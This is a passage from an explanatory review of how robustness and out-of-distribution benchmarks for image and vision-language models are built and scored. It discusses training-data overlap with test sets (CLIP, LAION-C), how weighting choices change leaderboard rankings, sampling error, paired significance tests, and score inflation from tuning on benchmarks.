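|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 78% | 70% | 77.2% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 88% | 50% | 84.2% |

Model 2 uses the background more. It gains 10 points on ordinary data and 7 on shifted data overall, but loses 20 on the pictures with misleading backgrounds.

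The line therefore seems to be real, but only for some kinds of shift. It tends to appear when clues that work on ordinary data still work on the shifted data, only less well. ImageNetV2 is such a case by design. When a clue stops working or reverses, a model's accuracy on the shifted data will depend on how much it relied on that clue, which ordinary accuracy can't show. A developer can't tell from the published lines which situation applies to a new kind of shift, and has to test several models on some labelled data from it.

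### One model instead of many

Correlations describe how models rank, but most users need to know how a model will perform. Suppose every model's ECE is 0.15 higher on shifted data than on ordinary data. The two sets of scores then have a correlation of exactly 1 and rank the models in the same order. But a model with an ECE of 0.02 on ordinary data has an ECE of 0.17 on shifted data, and an operator who relied on the first figure would set the wrong threshold.

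Even when the correlation is strong, individual models can fall far from the trend. For example, if 200 models have accuracies on shifted data with a standard deviation of 10 points and lie almost exactly on a line, moving one model 15 points below the line lowers R² by only about 0.01. That exception makes no difference to a researcher studying the trend, but it matters a good deal to a hospital using that model.

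Correlations between measurements across models can also stop holding after someone deliberately changes a model. For example, the more accurate networks in a collection may also be better calibrated. If a developer then adjusts one network's temperature, its calibration changes without changing its accuracy, so the developer has to measure calibration again.

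## Are the test sets still unfamiliar to models trained on web data?

A test set is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to particular training data. ImageNet-Sketch is OOD for a model trained on ImageNet, which contains few drawings. Hundreds of millions of web images probably include many drawings, so the same sketches may be fairly ordinary data for a model trained on them. In that case, a high score doesn't show that the model can handle something new.

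### What extra data did in 2020

In the 2020 tests by Taori and colleagues, extra training data increased effective robustness (ρ, the distance above the fitted line) the most, but its effect on new photographs was inconsistent.

| Network | Extra training data | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 points |
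| EfficientNet-L2 | JFT, Google's internal set of 300 million pictures | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | JFT | −0.23 points |

EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would have lost 8.6. The ResNet-101 did not benefit from the same image collection, so the number of pictures can't fully explain the difference. Taori and colleagues suggest the variety or quality of the labels may matter.

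They also trained networks on only 500, 250 or 125 of ImageNet's classes. This lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, as cutting the number of pictures per class had. A smaller ImageNet contains the same kinds of picture as the full one, so neither experiment tested what happens when new kinds are added. There is a hint in the results on ImageNet-R's paintings and sculptures, where one model trained with extra data had a ρ of 29.1 points, though others gained much less.

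Djolonga and colleagues varied the amount of training more systematically. They trained a ResNet-101 with three times the usual width, comparing a short run on 1 million pictures with a run ten times as long on 13 million. After the longer run, the network made 20–30% fewer errors on most of the shifted test sets. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the larger network removed another 5–20% of the errors. The longest run lowered accuracy unless the network was trained on all 13 million pictures.

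These are reductions in plain error, so they include any improvement that comes from a network being more accurate in general. Djolonga and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet improved only slightly, which suggests that this general improvement was small.

### CLIP's jump, and two explanations

CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, did far better on some of these sets than earlier models. The version Huang and colleagues tested got 74.0% of ImageNet-R right, compared with 57.8% for the best model without extra data in 2020. However, that version of CLIP was about nine points less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet.

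Shi and colleagues calculated effective robustness for ready-made models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. These had learned from LAION's captioned web pictures.

| Shifted test set | ρ with ImageNet as the only ordinary test set | ρ with ImageNet and LAION as ordinary test sets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +4.7 points | +0.4 points |
| ObjectNet | +6.9 points | −1.4 points |
| ImageNet-R | +39.8 points | +7.5 points |
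| ImageNet-Sketch | +38.9 points | −1.3 points |

When ImageNet is the only ordinary test set, the gains on renditions and sketches are several times as large as those on photographs. Learning from captions may have given CLIP a more general representation of dogs, for example, so that it recognises them in any medium. Or its web training data may have contained enough paintings and pencil drawings of dogs to explain the gains.

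A comparison among Shi and colleagues' own models favours the second explanation. They trained CLIP models with the same network designs on LAION and on YFCC, using up to 15 million captioned pictures from each. On ImageNetV2, the LAION and YFCC models had an average ρ 2.6 and 2.9 points higher, respectively, than ImageNet models. The leads were 18.9 and 6.2 points on ImageNet-R, and 16.3 and 3.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Both groups learned from captions, so captions alone can't explain why the LAION models did so much better on art. The averages are rough, because ρ varied a lot within each group.

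The small gains in the right-hand column of the table also fit the exposure explanation, because they mean the models do about as well on sketches as their accuracy on held-out LAION pictures suggests. The gains don't prove that explanation, since a model that generalised better for some other reason might also do better on those pictures.

The same thing happens without captions or web data. With CIFAR-10 as the only ordinary test set, networks trained on ImageNet had an average ρ of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, a re-collection of CIFAR-10. When Shi and colleagues added ImageNet as a second ordinary test set, the average fell to 0.6.

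Models made with WiSE-FT, which combines a CLIP model's weights from before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, kept more of their advantage. Those first trained on LAION had an average ρ of 4.7 points even with two ordinary test sets, and 10.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because the training distribution of a combined model is unclear.

### Removing the test-like pictures

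A more direct way to separate the explanations is to remove the suspicious pictures and retrain CLIP. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) did this with look-alikes, removing every training picture that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own pictures were. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, the study would remove any web picture whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6.

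The retrained models did not lose significant accuracy. They still did far better on the shifted sets than ImageNet models with matching performance, so close copies of the test pictures can't be the main reason for CLIP's results.

But the filter leaves most drawings in place. A sketch of a teapot would survive because it looks nothing like a sketch of a violin, and a model could still learn from it how people turn objects into lines. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by largely the same team, therefore built LAION-Natural, a training set without drawings or other renditions. It compared CLIP models trained on this set with models trained on equally large random samples of LAION, in which about 8% to 14% of the pictures were renditions.

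At every scale tested, CLIP was much less accurate on renditions when it was trained without them. Replacing 13 or 16 million of the training photographs with renditions hardly changed its accuracy on photographs but had a large effect on its accuracy on renditions.

The two experiments are compatible, because CLIP needs to have seen the same kind of picture as the test picture, but not a near-copy of it. A CLIP model that recognises an unfamiliar sketch is generalising from other sketches. That is useful but easier than generalising from photographs alone, which ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were supposed to test. This is the best available evidence on renditions, because the team changed the training data while keeping its size the same. It is weaker evidence about ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, whose photographs differ from ImageNet's in ways that are harder to filter out.

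### Why ImageNet-C needed a successor

Synthetic shifts are also familiar to models trained on web data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on LAION has already seen such damage. Scores on ImageNet-C have also flattened out. Average accuracy stays near or above 60% at every corruption strength, so the benchmark no longer separates good models well.

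Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with part of another photograph of a similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments, each in the average colour of its area.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars.
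- **Stickers** pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes the squares of a 14 by 14 grid alternately lighter and darker.

Each distortion comes in five strengths. Li and colleagues applied them to 273 ImageNet test photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which makes 131,040 pictures. They chose broad classes so that people could take the test too. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at the weakest setting and about 92% at the strongest.

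### Is LAION-C really unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. The first is their search, which found images similar to those in ImageNet-C, but they report no comparable search for LAION-C. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established styles, so the web probably contains some examples of both.

They also point out that LAION-C is much harder than ImageNet-C for the same models. This is weak evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar, because a familiar test can also be hard. For example, a dog that is 92% covered is difficult to recognise even for a model that has seen many covered dogs.

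The best evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two collections of pictures differ in the average and spread of their features, as computed by a network, here CLIP. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, so LAION-C is less like typical web data, at least in CLIP's features. However, FID compares whole collections, so LAION could contain a million mosaics without much effect on its averages.

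Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted pictures still contain enough information to be classified. They fine-tuned one large CLIP network on more than 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 99.8% to 99.2%.

In this experiment, exposure alone raised the network's score on one distortion by 42 points without making it any better at ordinary photographs. If a developer's training data included such pictures, nobody could tell from the score whether the model had become more robust in general.

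### Models and people on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score about 6%.

| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Luminance | Stickers | Shapes | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
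| EVA-G | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 53.4 | 81.0 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H, CLIP on LAION | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 88.2 | 24.6 | 64.4 | 57.3 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21K | 46.4 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 17.6 | 42.4 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B, CLIP on LAION | 36.8 | 35.8 | 35.2 | 54.0 | 19.2 | 37.6 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
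| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 38.1 | 60.9 | 50.2 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 47.0 |

Some of the figures for shapes and stickers are doubtful. A second table in the paper breaks down the ViT-H network's results by strength, and its figures average 12% for shapes, not 64%, and 45% for stickers, not 25%.

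The large modern networks did far better than the ResNet-50 on distortions that they had probably seen rarely or never. This is evidence that models have become better at handling unfamiliar pictures, but it is not clear that web data is the reason. The two ViT-B networks have almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet (85.5% and 85.4%), but on the distorted pictures the one trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled collection, beat the one trained on LAION by 11 points. The two networks also divide pictures into patches of different sizes, so this comparison is inconclusive.

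A model's training task can resemble a test even if its training images don't. EVA-G learned partly by predicting hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help when stickers or shapes cover part of a test image.

The human scores come from 19 students, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. Each student saw 600 pictures with only two kinds of distortion, so the "best person" score combines the best performers on each distortion. About six people saw each distortion, while the best model was picked from dozens. A fairer summary is that the strongest models roughly match people on mosaics, lines and glitches and clearly beat them on the other three.

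They don't seem to do it in the same way. Li and colleagues measured whether models and people fail on the same pictures, using

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a model gets 60% right and a person 50%. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of the pictures. If they agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. The measured values were all below 0.5. When stickers hide almost the whole object, some models probably use the strips of background between the stickers, which raises their LAION-C scores but isn't what most people would mean by recognising the object.

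### Vision-language models in 2026

Newer benchmarks test models that answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths, to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions. It tests 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

On MMBench, the set that depends more on the pictures, these models often coped well with damage that is common on the web. Strong changes in brightness lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average, but mild glass blur lowered them by 8.1. The worst alteration lowered one model's score by 33.9 points. Strong artefacts from enlarging the picture and strong elastic stretching did the most harm.

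This complicates the argument against ImageNet-C, because glass blur, zoom blur and elastic stretching are among its 15 corruptions. Li and colleagues give examples of web pictures for each of its four groups, but some corruptions within a group may be rare on the web and still unfamiliar to current models. Saxena and colleagues offer a different explanation. Most of these models cut a picture into patches, and stretching or resampling disturbs the structure within a patch more than a change in brightness does. They didn't examine the training data, so both explanations remain open.

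Turning the pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. Upside-down pictures are presumably rare in training data. But these changes can also make a question harder or change its correct answer, for instance when the question is about a colour or what is at the top, so part of the drop may not reflect a weakness in the models.

A vision-language model can also seem robust because it barely uses the picture. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every question without the picture and called the difference in accuracy the visual gain. It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, university-style questions. A ten-point loss would be 21% of the visual gain on MMBench and 84% on MMMU-Pro. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored slightly higher on MMMU-Pro with damaged pictures than with clean ones. Its small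 losses on that benchmark are evidence that it answers largely from the text.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audits 22 vision-language models on pictures that are difficult but not digitally corrupted. One set is ImageNet-A. Another contains photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat with a "dog" label.

SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, was the most robust overall. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks often did worse than ordinary CLIP, scoring 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with misleading words. Similarly, robustness methods in 2020 mainly helped with shifts like those they had prepared the model for.

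Exposure to web data can also do harm. Jia and colleagues attribute CLIP's errors on the misleading words to its web training, which led it to rely on any text in the picture. Text on a web picture often names what the picture shows, so relying on it usually works. A classifier trained only on ImageNet's labels would have been less likely to learn this habit.

SigLIP2's lead is harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues suspect that more varied training data explains it, but they compared already trained models without varying the data. Their third test set consists of generated animal pictures, and they refined the prompts until a target classifier misclassified at least 84% of the pictures. As with ImageNet-A, scores on this set partly reflect which model was used to select the pictures.

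The older test sets are still difficult, at least for open models of moderate size. The CLIP version that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026 misclassified more than half of the images in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, even though training on web pictures may have made sketches familiar to it. Comparable scores for the largest commercial models are hard to find.

### When the training data are secret

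Neither Shi and colleagues' method nor the removal experiments work on a commercial model whose developer keeps its training data private. Outsiders can still measure such a model's accuracy on sketches, but they can't tell whether it had to generalise to them.

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one, which could come from exposure during training, from generalisation or from both. If a model fails on mild glass blur, it isn't robust to it, whatever it trained on.

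New test pictures help only partly. Pictures made after a model finished training can't have been in its training data, but others in the same style, such as sketches, may have been. A new style of distortion is better, though it may not stay new for long. LAION-C has been free to download since its release, and it comes with a request that developers not train on it. The fine-tuning experiment shows that the scores would mean little if they did, even by accident.

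For many users, it doesn't matter whether the test images are unfamiliar to the model. Someone who runs a search engine for drawings wants a model that recognises drawings, and one that learned to do so from ten million other drawings is a good choice. High accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is relevant evidence for that user whether or not the model trained on drawings.

The explanation matters to someone whose pictures are unlike anything on the web, such as a factory with a new kind of thermal camera. If CLIP is accurate on sketches because it was trained on sketches, the factory has little reason to expect similar accuracy on thermal images. LAION-C is a somewhat better guide, because its distortions are probably rarer in models' training data, but a few hundred labelled pictures from the factory's own camera would be better still.

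## How far can a single robustness ranking be trusted?

A leaderboard reduces each model's grid of scores to one position. Building one requires choosing the datasets, a metric, a way of preparing the images and a rule for combining the results, and any of these choices can change the ranking. In this invented example, two models are evaluated on the same three tests.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
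|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 66 | 50 | 52 |

On the first two sets, B has the higher average, 58 to 55. When the third set is included, A leads 56.7 to 56.0. B leads again if the evaluator compares the models' lowest scores (50 to 40) or their geometric means (55.6 to 55.2). The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, and it favours even results. A leads two to one if the evaluator counts the sets each model wins.

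The rankings differ because each model scores higher than the other on at least one set. If Sets 1 and 3 have equal weight, A has the higher average only when Set 2 has less than 37.5% of the total weight. If A had scored higher than B on all three sets, no choice of weights could have put B ahead.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

*GRPO-TTA* (Li, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) compares 12 ways of using CLIP by their "OOD average", the mean accuracy on four ImageNet variants. Most of the methods adapt CLIP to the test images, which a standard robustness benchmark forbids, but the average is calculated the same way. One of them, RLCF, uses reinforcement learning and raises the average from 57.2% to 69.6%.

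| | CLIP | RLCF | Gain | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 47.8% | 71.2% | 23.4 points | 47% |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.9% | 67.6% | 6.7 points | 14% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 85.3% | 11.4 points | 23% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1% | 54.3% | 8.2 points | 16% |

Nearly half of RLCF's gain comes from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Without that set, the average gain falls from 12.4 points to 8.8. All four sets have the same weight, but the sets where the methods differ most have the most influence on the ranking. Accuracy varies by 25 points across the 12 methods on ImageNet-A and by only 8 on ImageNetV2.

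With equal weights, a point of accuracy on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, which have 200 classes, also counts the same as a point on the other two sets, which have 1,000. Each set counts equally regardless of size, although ImageNet-Sketch has almost seven times as many pictures as ImageNet-A. Weighting each picture equally instead would cut ImageNet-A's share of RLCF's gain to 18%.

These choices change the order in the middle of the ranking. TPT and DiffTPT adjust CLIP's text prompt for each test image, while CoCoOp learns its prompts beforehand from a few labelled examples.

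| | Average of the four sets | Average without ImageNet-A | All pictures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 60.8% | 62.8% | 59.0% |
| DiffTPT | 60.6% | 62.3% | 58.0% |
| CoCoOp | 59.9% | 63.0% | 58.9% |

CoCoOp ranks first, second or third of the three, depending on the weights. The top two places in the full ranking are the same under any weighting, because GRPO-TTA, the paper's own method, has the highest accuracy on all four sets and RLCF has the second highest.

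An evaluator can prevent one dataset from dominating by averaging ranks instead of scores, but the result then depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose A beats B on two datasets and B beats A on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 to 1.67. Then two weaker models are added that rank below both A and B on the first two datasets but between them on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's stay at 2, 2 and 1. B now has the better average, 1.67 to 2, although neither model has changed.

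### Error or gap

Wenzel and colleagues measured the error of nine networks on shifted data and the gap between that error and ordinary error, then averaged both over their pairs of datasets. The table shows five of the networks. ViT-B is an original Vision Transformer, and DeiT and Swin are later variants.

| | Ordinary error | Shifted error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.101 | 0.364 | 0.263 |
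| Swin | 0.111 | 0.371 | 0.260 |
| ViT-B | 0.124 | 0.384 | 0.259 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.124 | 0.406 | 0.283 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.145 | 0.443 | 0.298 |

DeiT has the lowest shifted error, and ViT-B has the smallest gap. But their gaps differ by 0.004, and each has a standard error of 0.006, so the difference is not a good reason to prefer ViT-B. ResNet-50 ranks fourth of the nine models by shifted error but eighth by gap. DenseNet-169 is last on both measures.

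Wenzel and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of designs, because they downloaded networks that other teams had pretrained with different recipes and sometimes on different data. These differences in recipe may explain part of the order.

### How the evaluator prepares the images

The same trained network can earn different scores at different image sizes, as Djolonga and colleagues found on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

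The usual test procedure shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre. For a picture in 4:3 format, this discards about 43% of the area, including any object near the edge. Training uses random crops of many sizes and shapes, so objects appear at different sizes in training and testing. Testing at a higher resolution can reduce this mismatch.

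The effect of test resolution varies by dataset and by model, so it can change a ranking. On ImageNet-C, the best test resolution was often the training resolution, because the published pictures are only 224 pixels wide and enlarging them adds no detail. On the video datasets, a higher resolution substantially helped small ResNets and EfficientNets but not large ones.

Djolonga and colleagues also tried FixRes, which briefly retrains a trained network on pictures prepared as they will be in the test. It hardly improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but often improved it substantially on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. A team that uses FixRes could therefore overtake a rival on these two datasets with nearly the same network. The improvement is real if the team will also prepare its pictures this way in use. Higher resolution needs more computation, and a 384×384 picture has nearly three times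 as many pixels as a 224×224 one, so a fair comparison should report the computation used.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the pictures that its makers could have collected, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model's accuracy is p on n independent pictures, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 1,109 pictures has a standard error of 1.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.7 points, either side of the score, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be between 67.3% and 72.7%. For the same score on the 7,500 pictures of ImageNet-A, the margin would be 1.0 point.

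ImageNet-C has 3.75 million images, but they are altered copies of only 50,000 photographs. Altered copies add less information than new photographs would, so error bars calculated as if all the images were independent will be too narrow.

The top-ranked model's score also tends to be partly luck. If 20 models each had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 72.6% on the 1,109 pictures. Real models make many of the same errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

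### Comparing two models on the same pictures

Two models with overlapping error bars can still differ reliably, because evaluators usually test them on the same pictures. Hard pictures lower both scores, and comparing the models picture by picture cancels out this shared difficulty. Here are invented results for the 1,109 pictures.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 735 | 41 |
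| Model A wrong | 19 | 314 |

A scores 70.0% and B 68.0%. If they had taken separate tests of this size, the difference would be 2.0 points, give or take 3.8, and could easily be chance. In a paired comparison, only the 60 pictures that exactly one model got right affect the difference. Let b be the number that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. The standard error of the difference is then

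√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives 0.7 points, so the difference is 2.0 points, give or take 1.4. McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. It treats the 60 pictures as tosses of a fair coin, which would split at least as unevenly as 41 to 19 less than 1% of the time.

The advantage shrinks when the models fail on different pictures. If exactly one model had been right on each of 300 pictures, A on 161 and B on 139, A would still lead by two points, but 300 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven more than a fifth of the time. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so readers can't run this test unless the evaluator publishes the results for each picture.

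In Wenzel and colleagues' table, DeiT's shifted error is 2.0 points lower than ViT-B's, and each figure has a standard error of 0.8 points. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Both networks were evaluated on the same tests, so a paired comparison might show whether the difference is significant, but the averages alone can't.

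They did use a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to compare fine-tuning with and without altered copies of the training images. It ranks the differences between paired results by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same method. Training on altered copies generally improved accuracy, particularly on shifted data.

A Wilcoxon test that compares models across datasets needs enough datasets to support a claim about shifts in general. With four datasets, the smallest one-sided p-value it can give is 1/16, or 0.0625, even when one model wins on all four. GRPO-TTA's wins on all four ImageNet variants would therefore miss the usual 0.05 threshold, however many images each set contained.

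### Tuning on the benchmark

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much tuning on a benchmark inflates scores in OOD detection, the flagging of pictures from unknown classes. Some detectors are trained on examples of such pictures and then tested on others from the same dataset. This test catches a detector that has memorised individual pictures, but not one that has learned to recognise the dataset.

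Lee and Kang therefore also tested each detector on a dataset they had not used to fit it. The table gives AUROC in percent, where 50 corresponds to random guessing.

| What the detector fits | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
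| Weights for 13 summary numbers | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| A weight for every internal feature | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the most flexible detector in the table ranks first on the usual test by more than nine points but last on an unseen dataset, behind the detector with no fitted parameters. On ImageNet, it still ranks first but loses most of its lead. The number of adjustable parameters mattered much less than whether the detector had information about which class an image resembled.

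Light tuning can be harmless. Lee and Kang found no inflation on either benchmark when they chose the single constant on a separate validation dataset, as researchers often do.

These figures come from a different task, so they don't show how much tuning inflates accuracy on shifted images. But a team that chooses its image resolution by its ImageNet-A score runs a similar risk. The DomainBed paper calls any choice based on the test data "oracle selection" and says results obtained that way should carry a disclaimer.

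### Different shifts, different orders

The best model for light snow may not be the best for heavy snow. Suppose Model X scores 80, 75, 70, 65 and 60 as the snow gets heavier, and Model Y scores 85, 80, 75, 65 and 40. X has the higher average, 70 to 69, but Y is better on the three mildest levels, which may be the only ones a user encounters.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in more than 40 classifiers. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, then gradually strengthened one of 14 shifts, such as snow, fog, or a cartoon or painting style. A filter removed pictures that no longer showed the right object. The final set has 32,028 pictures at each of six levels, including the unshifted one.

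In one comparison of network designs, the models ranked the same at every strength of the cartoon style. With the painting style, however, the original Vision Transformer lost less accuracy than the others when the shift was weak and more when it was strong. Dünkel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy at several strengths instead of a single average.

They also recorded each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which a model misclassifies it. Failures under snow built up gradually as strength increased, whereas many failures in the cartoon style came at about the same strength. This may be because ImageNet has a "comic book" class, and a cartoon of a dog may look more like a comic book than a dog.

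Some of the changes in rank may be small. Dünkel and colleagues count two models as tied when their intervals of one standard error overlap. If the models' errors were independent, two equally good models would be counted as different about 16% of the time. False differences are probably rarer than that, because all the models classify the same pictures and their errors are therefore related. The pictures are also generated, and changing their style can change other things in them. The study is good evidence that the ranking can depend on the strength of a shift, but weaker evidence about which model will do best in real snow.

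### Benchmarks that disagree about the same problem

Benchmarks with the same stated purpose can produce opposite rankings. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examines tests of methods meant to stop a model from relying on misleading clues. In Waterbirds, for example, the background is a clue to the type of bird, and the score is accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

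Bell and colleagues started from Yang and colleagues' 2023 results for 22 methods. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, another image dataset. The best method on Waterbirds, DFR, was second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about equally on both datasets, so the disagreement isn't due to one test being too easy to separate the methods.

In the researchers' own table, eight different methods each come first on at least one of 11 benchmarks. LISA is now the best on Waterbirds, instead of DFR. The researchers also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds, and a third method, ReWeight, came first there. If first place changes between two such similar tests, winning one of them is weak evidence that a method is the best.

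Averaging the benchmarks would hide these disagreements, so Bell and colleagues propose three checks of whether a benchmark is a valid test:

- Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should agree most with benchmarks in which the misleading clue causes a similar amount of difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, they train one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst group:

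K = log (probability from the reweighted model / probability from the ordinary model)

K is 1.32 for Waterbirds, where reweighting helps, and −0.47 for NICO++, where it hurts. NICO++ is hard, apparently for reasons other than a misleading clue, which may explain why the methods rank so differently on it. ImageNetBG, a test with changed backgrounds, fails all three checks. Ordinary training does almost equally well on all the dataset's groups, and the methods' scores are close together.

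Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data, then use the benchmark with the closest K to choose a method. This is more sensible than averaging all the benchmarks. But it requires group labels, and the third check depends on K capturing what matters about a benchmark.

### An average within one test set

Even a score from one test set is an average over different kinds of questions. Suppose 80% of a biology test is about microbes, 10% about animals and 10% about plants, and a language model gets 90%, 50% and 50% of these questions right. Its overall score is 82%, but if the three subjects are weighted equally, its average is 63%.

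Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, developed a measure called HARMONY to find such totals. They group the questions on which a model gives similar probabilities, then compare the accuracy aᵢ of each group with the overall accuracy μ:

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

HARMONY = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

Here wᵢ is a group's share of the questions, k is the number of groups, and the values of pᵢ add up to 1. The width b grows with the typical spread of the groups' accuracies but is always at least two points. HARMONY is close to 1 when many groups of similar size have accuracies near the average, and it is close to 0 in the biology example.

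The researchers calculated HARMONY for 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed questions that were very similar to others. Total accuracy often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a medical test with low HARMONY, and stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. But they had removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, which alone would tend to cause larger changes.

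HARMONY can mislead when read alone. If the model in the biology example got 82% right in every subject, its overall accuracy would describe all three exactly, but HARMONY would be only 0.58 because the subjects differ in size. For three subjects of equal size, accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60% give almost the same HARMONY (0.98) as accuracies of 49%, 50% and 51% (0.99), because b adapts to the spread. A table of accuracy by subject is longer but easier to interpret.

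### Composite scores

Some researchers combine different properties as well as different datasets. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) give a model five scores between 0 and 1, for ordinary accuracy, accuracy under shift, resistance to attacks, calibration and OOD detection. Their holistic reliability score is the plain average of the five.

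In tests of more than 500 models on three real-world tasks, the five properties were largely independent. This is a good reason to measure all five, but also a reason not to average them. If five unrelated scores vary equally, their average has a correlation of only 0.45 with each, so it accounts for a fifth of the variation in any one of them. A model that scores 0.7 on every property has the same average as one that scores 0.95, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.65. If the 0.1 is for resistance to attacks, the second model would be a poor choice for a spam filter but could be a good one for sorting a museum's photographs.

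The composite score is more useful for finding methods that improve several properties. More training data, ensembles and fine-tuning from large pretrained models all raised it. But a large gain in one property could also raise the average, so the separate scores are still needed to show that a method improves several.

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) gives separate quality and stability scores to models that predict where road users will move. Quality compares a model's errors with those of a naive predictor that does not use information about the map or other road users, while stability compares them with the model's own errors without shift. Each score averages five error measures, and a score above 1 means the model did better than the reference used for that score.

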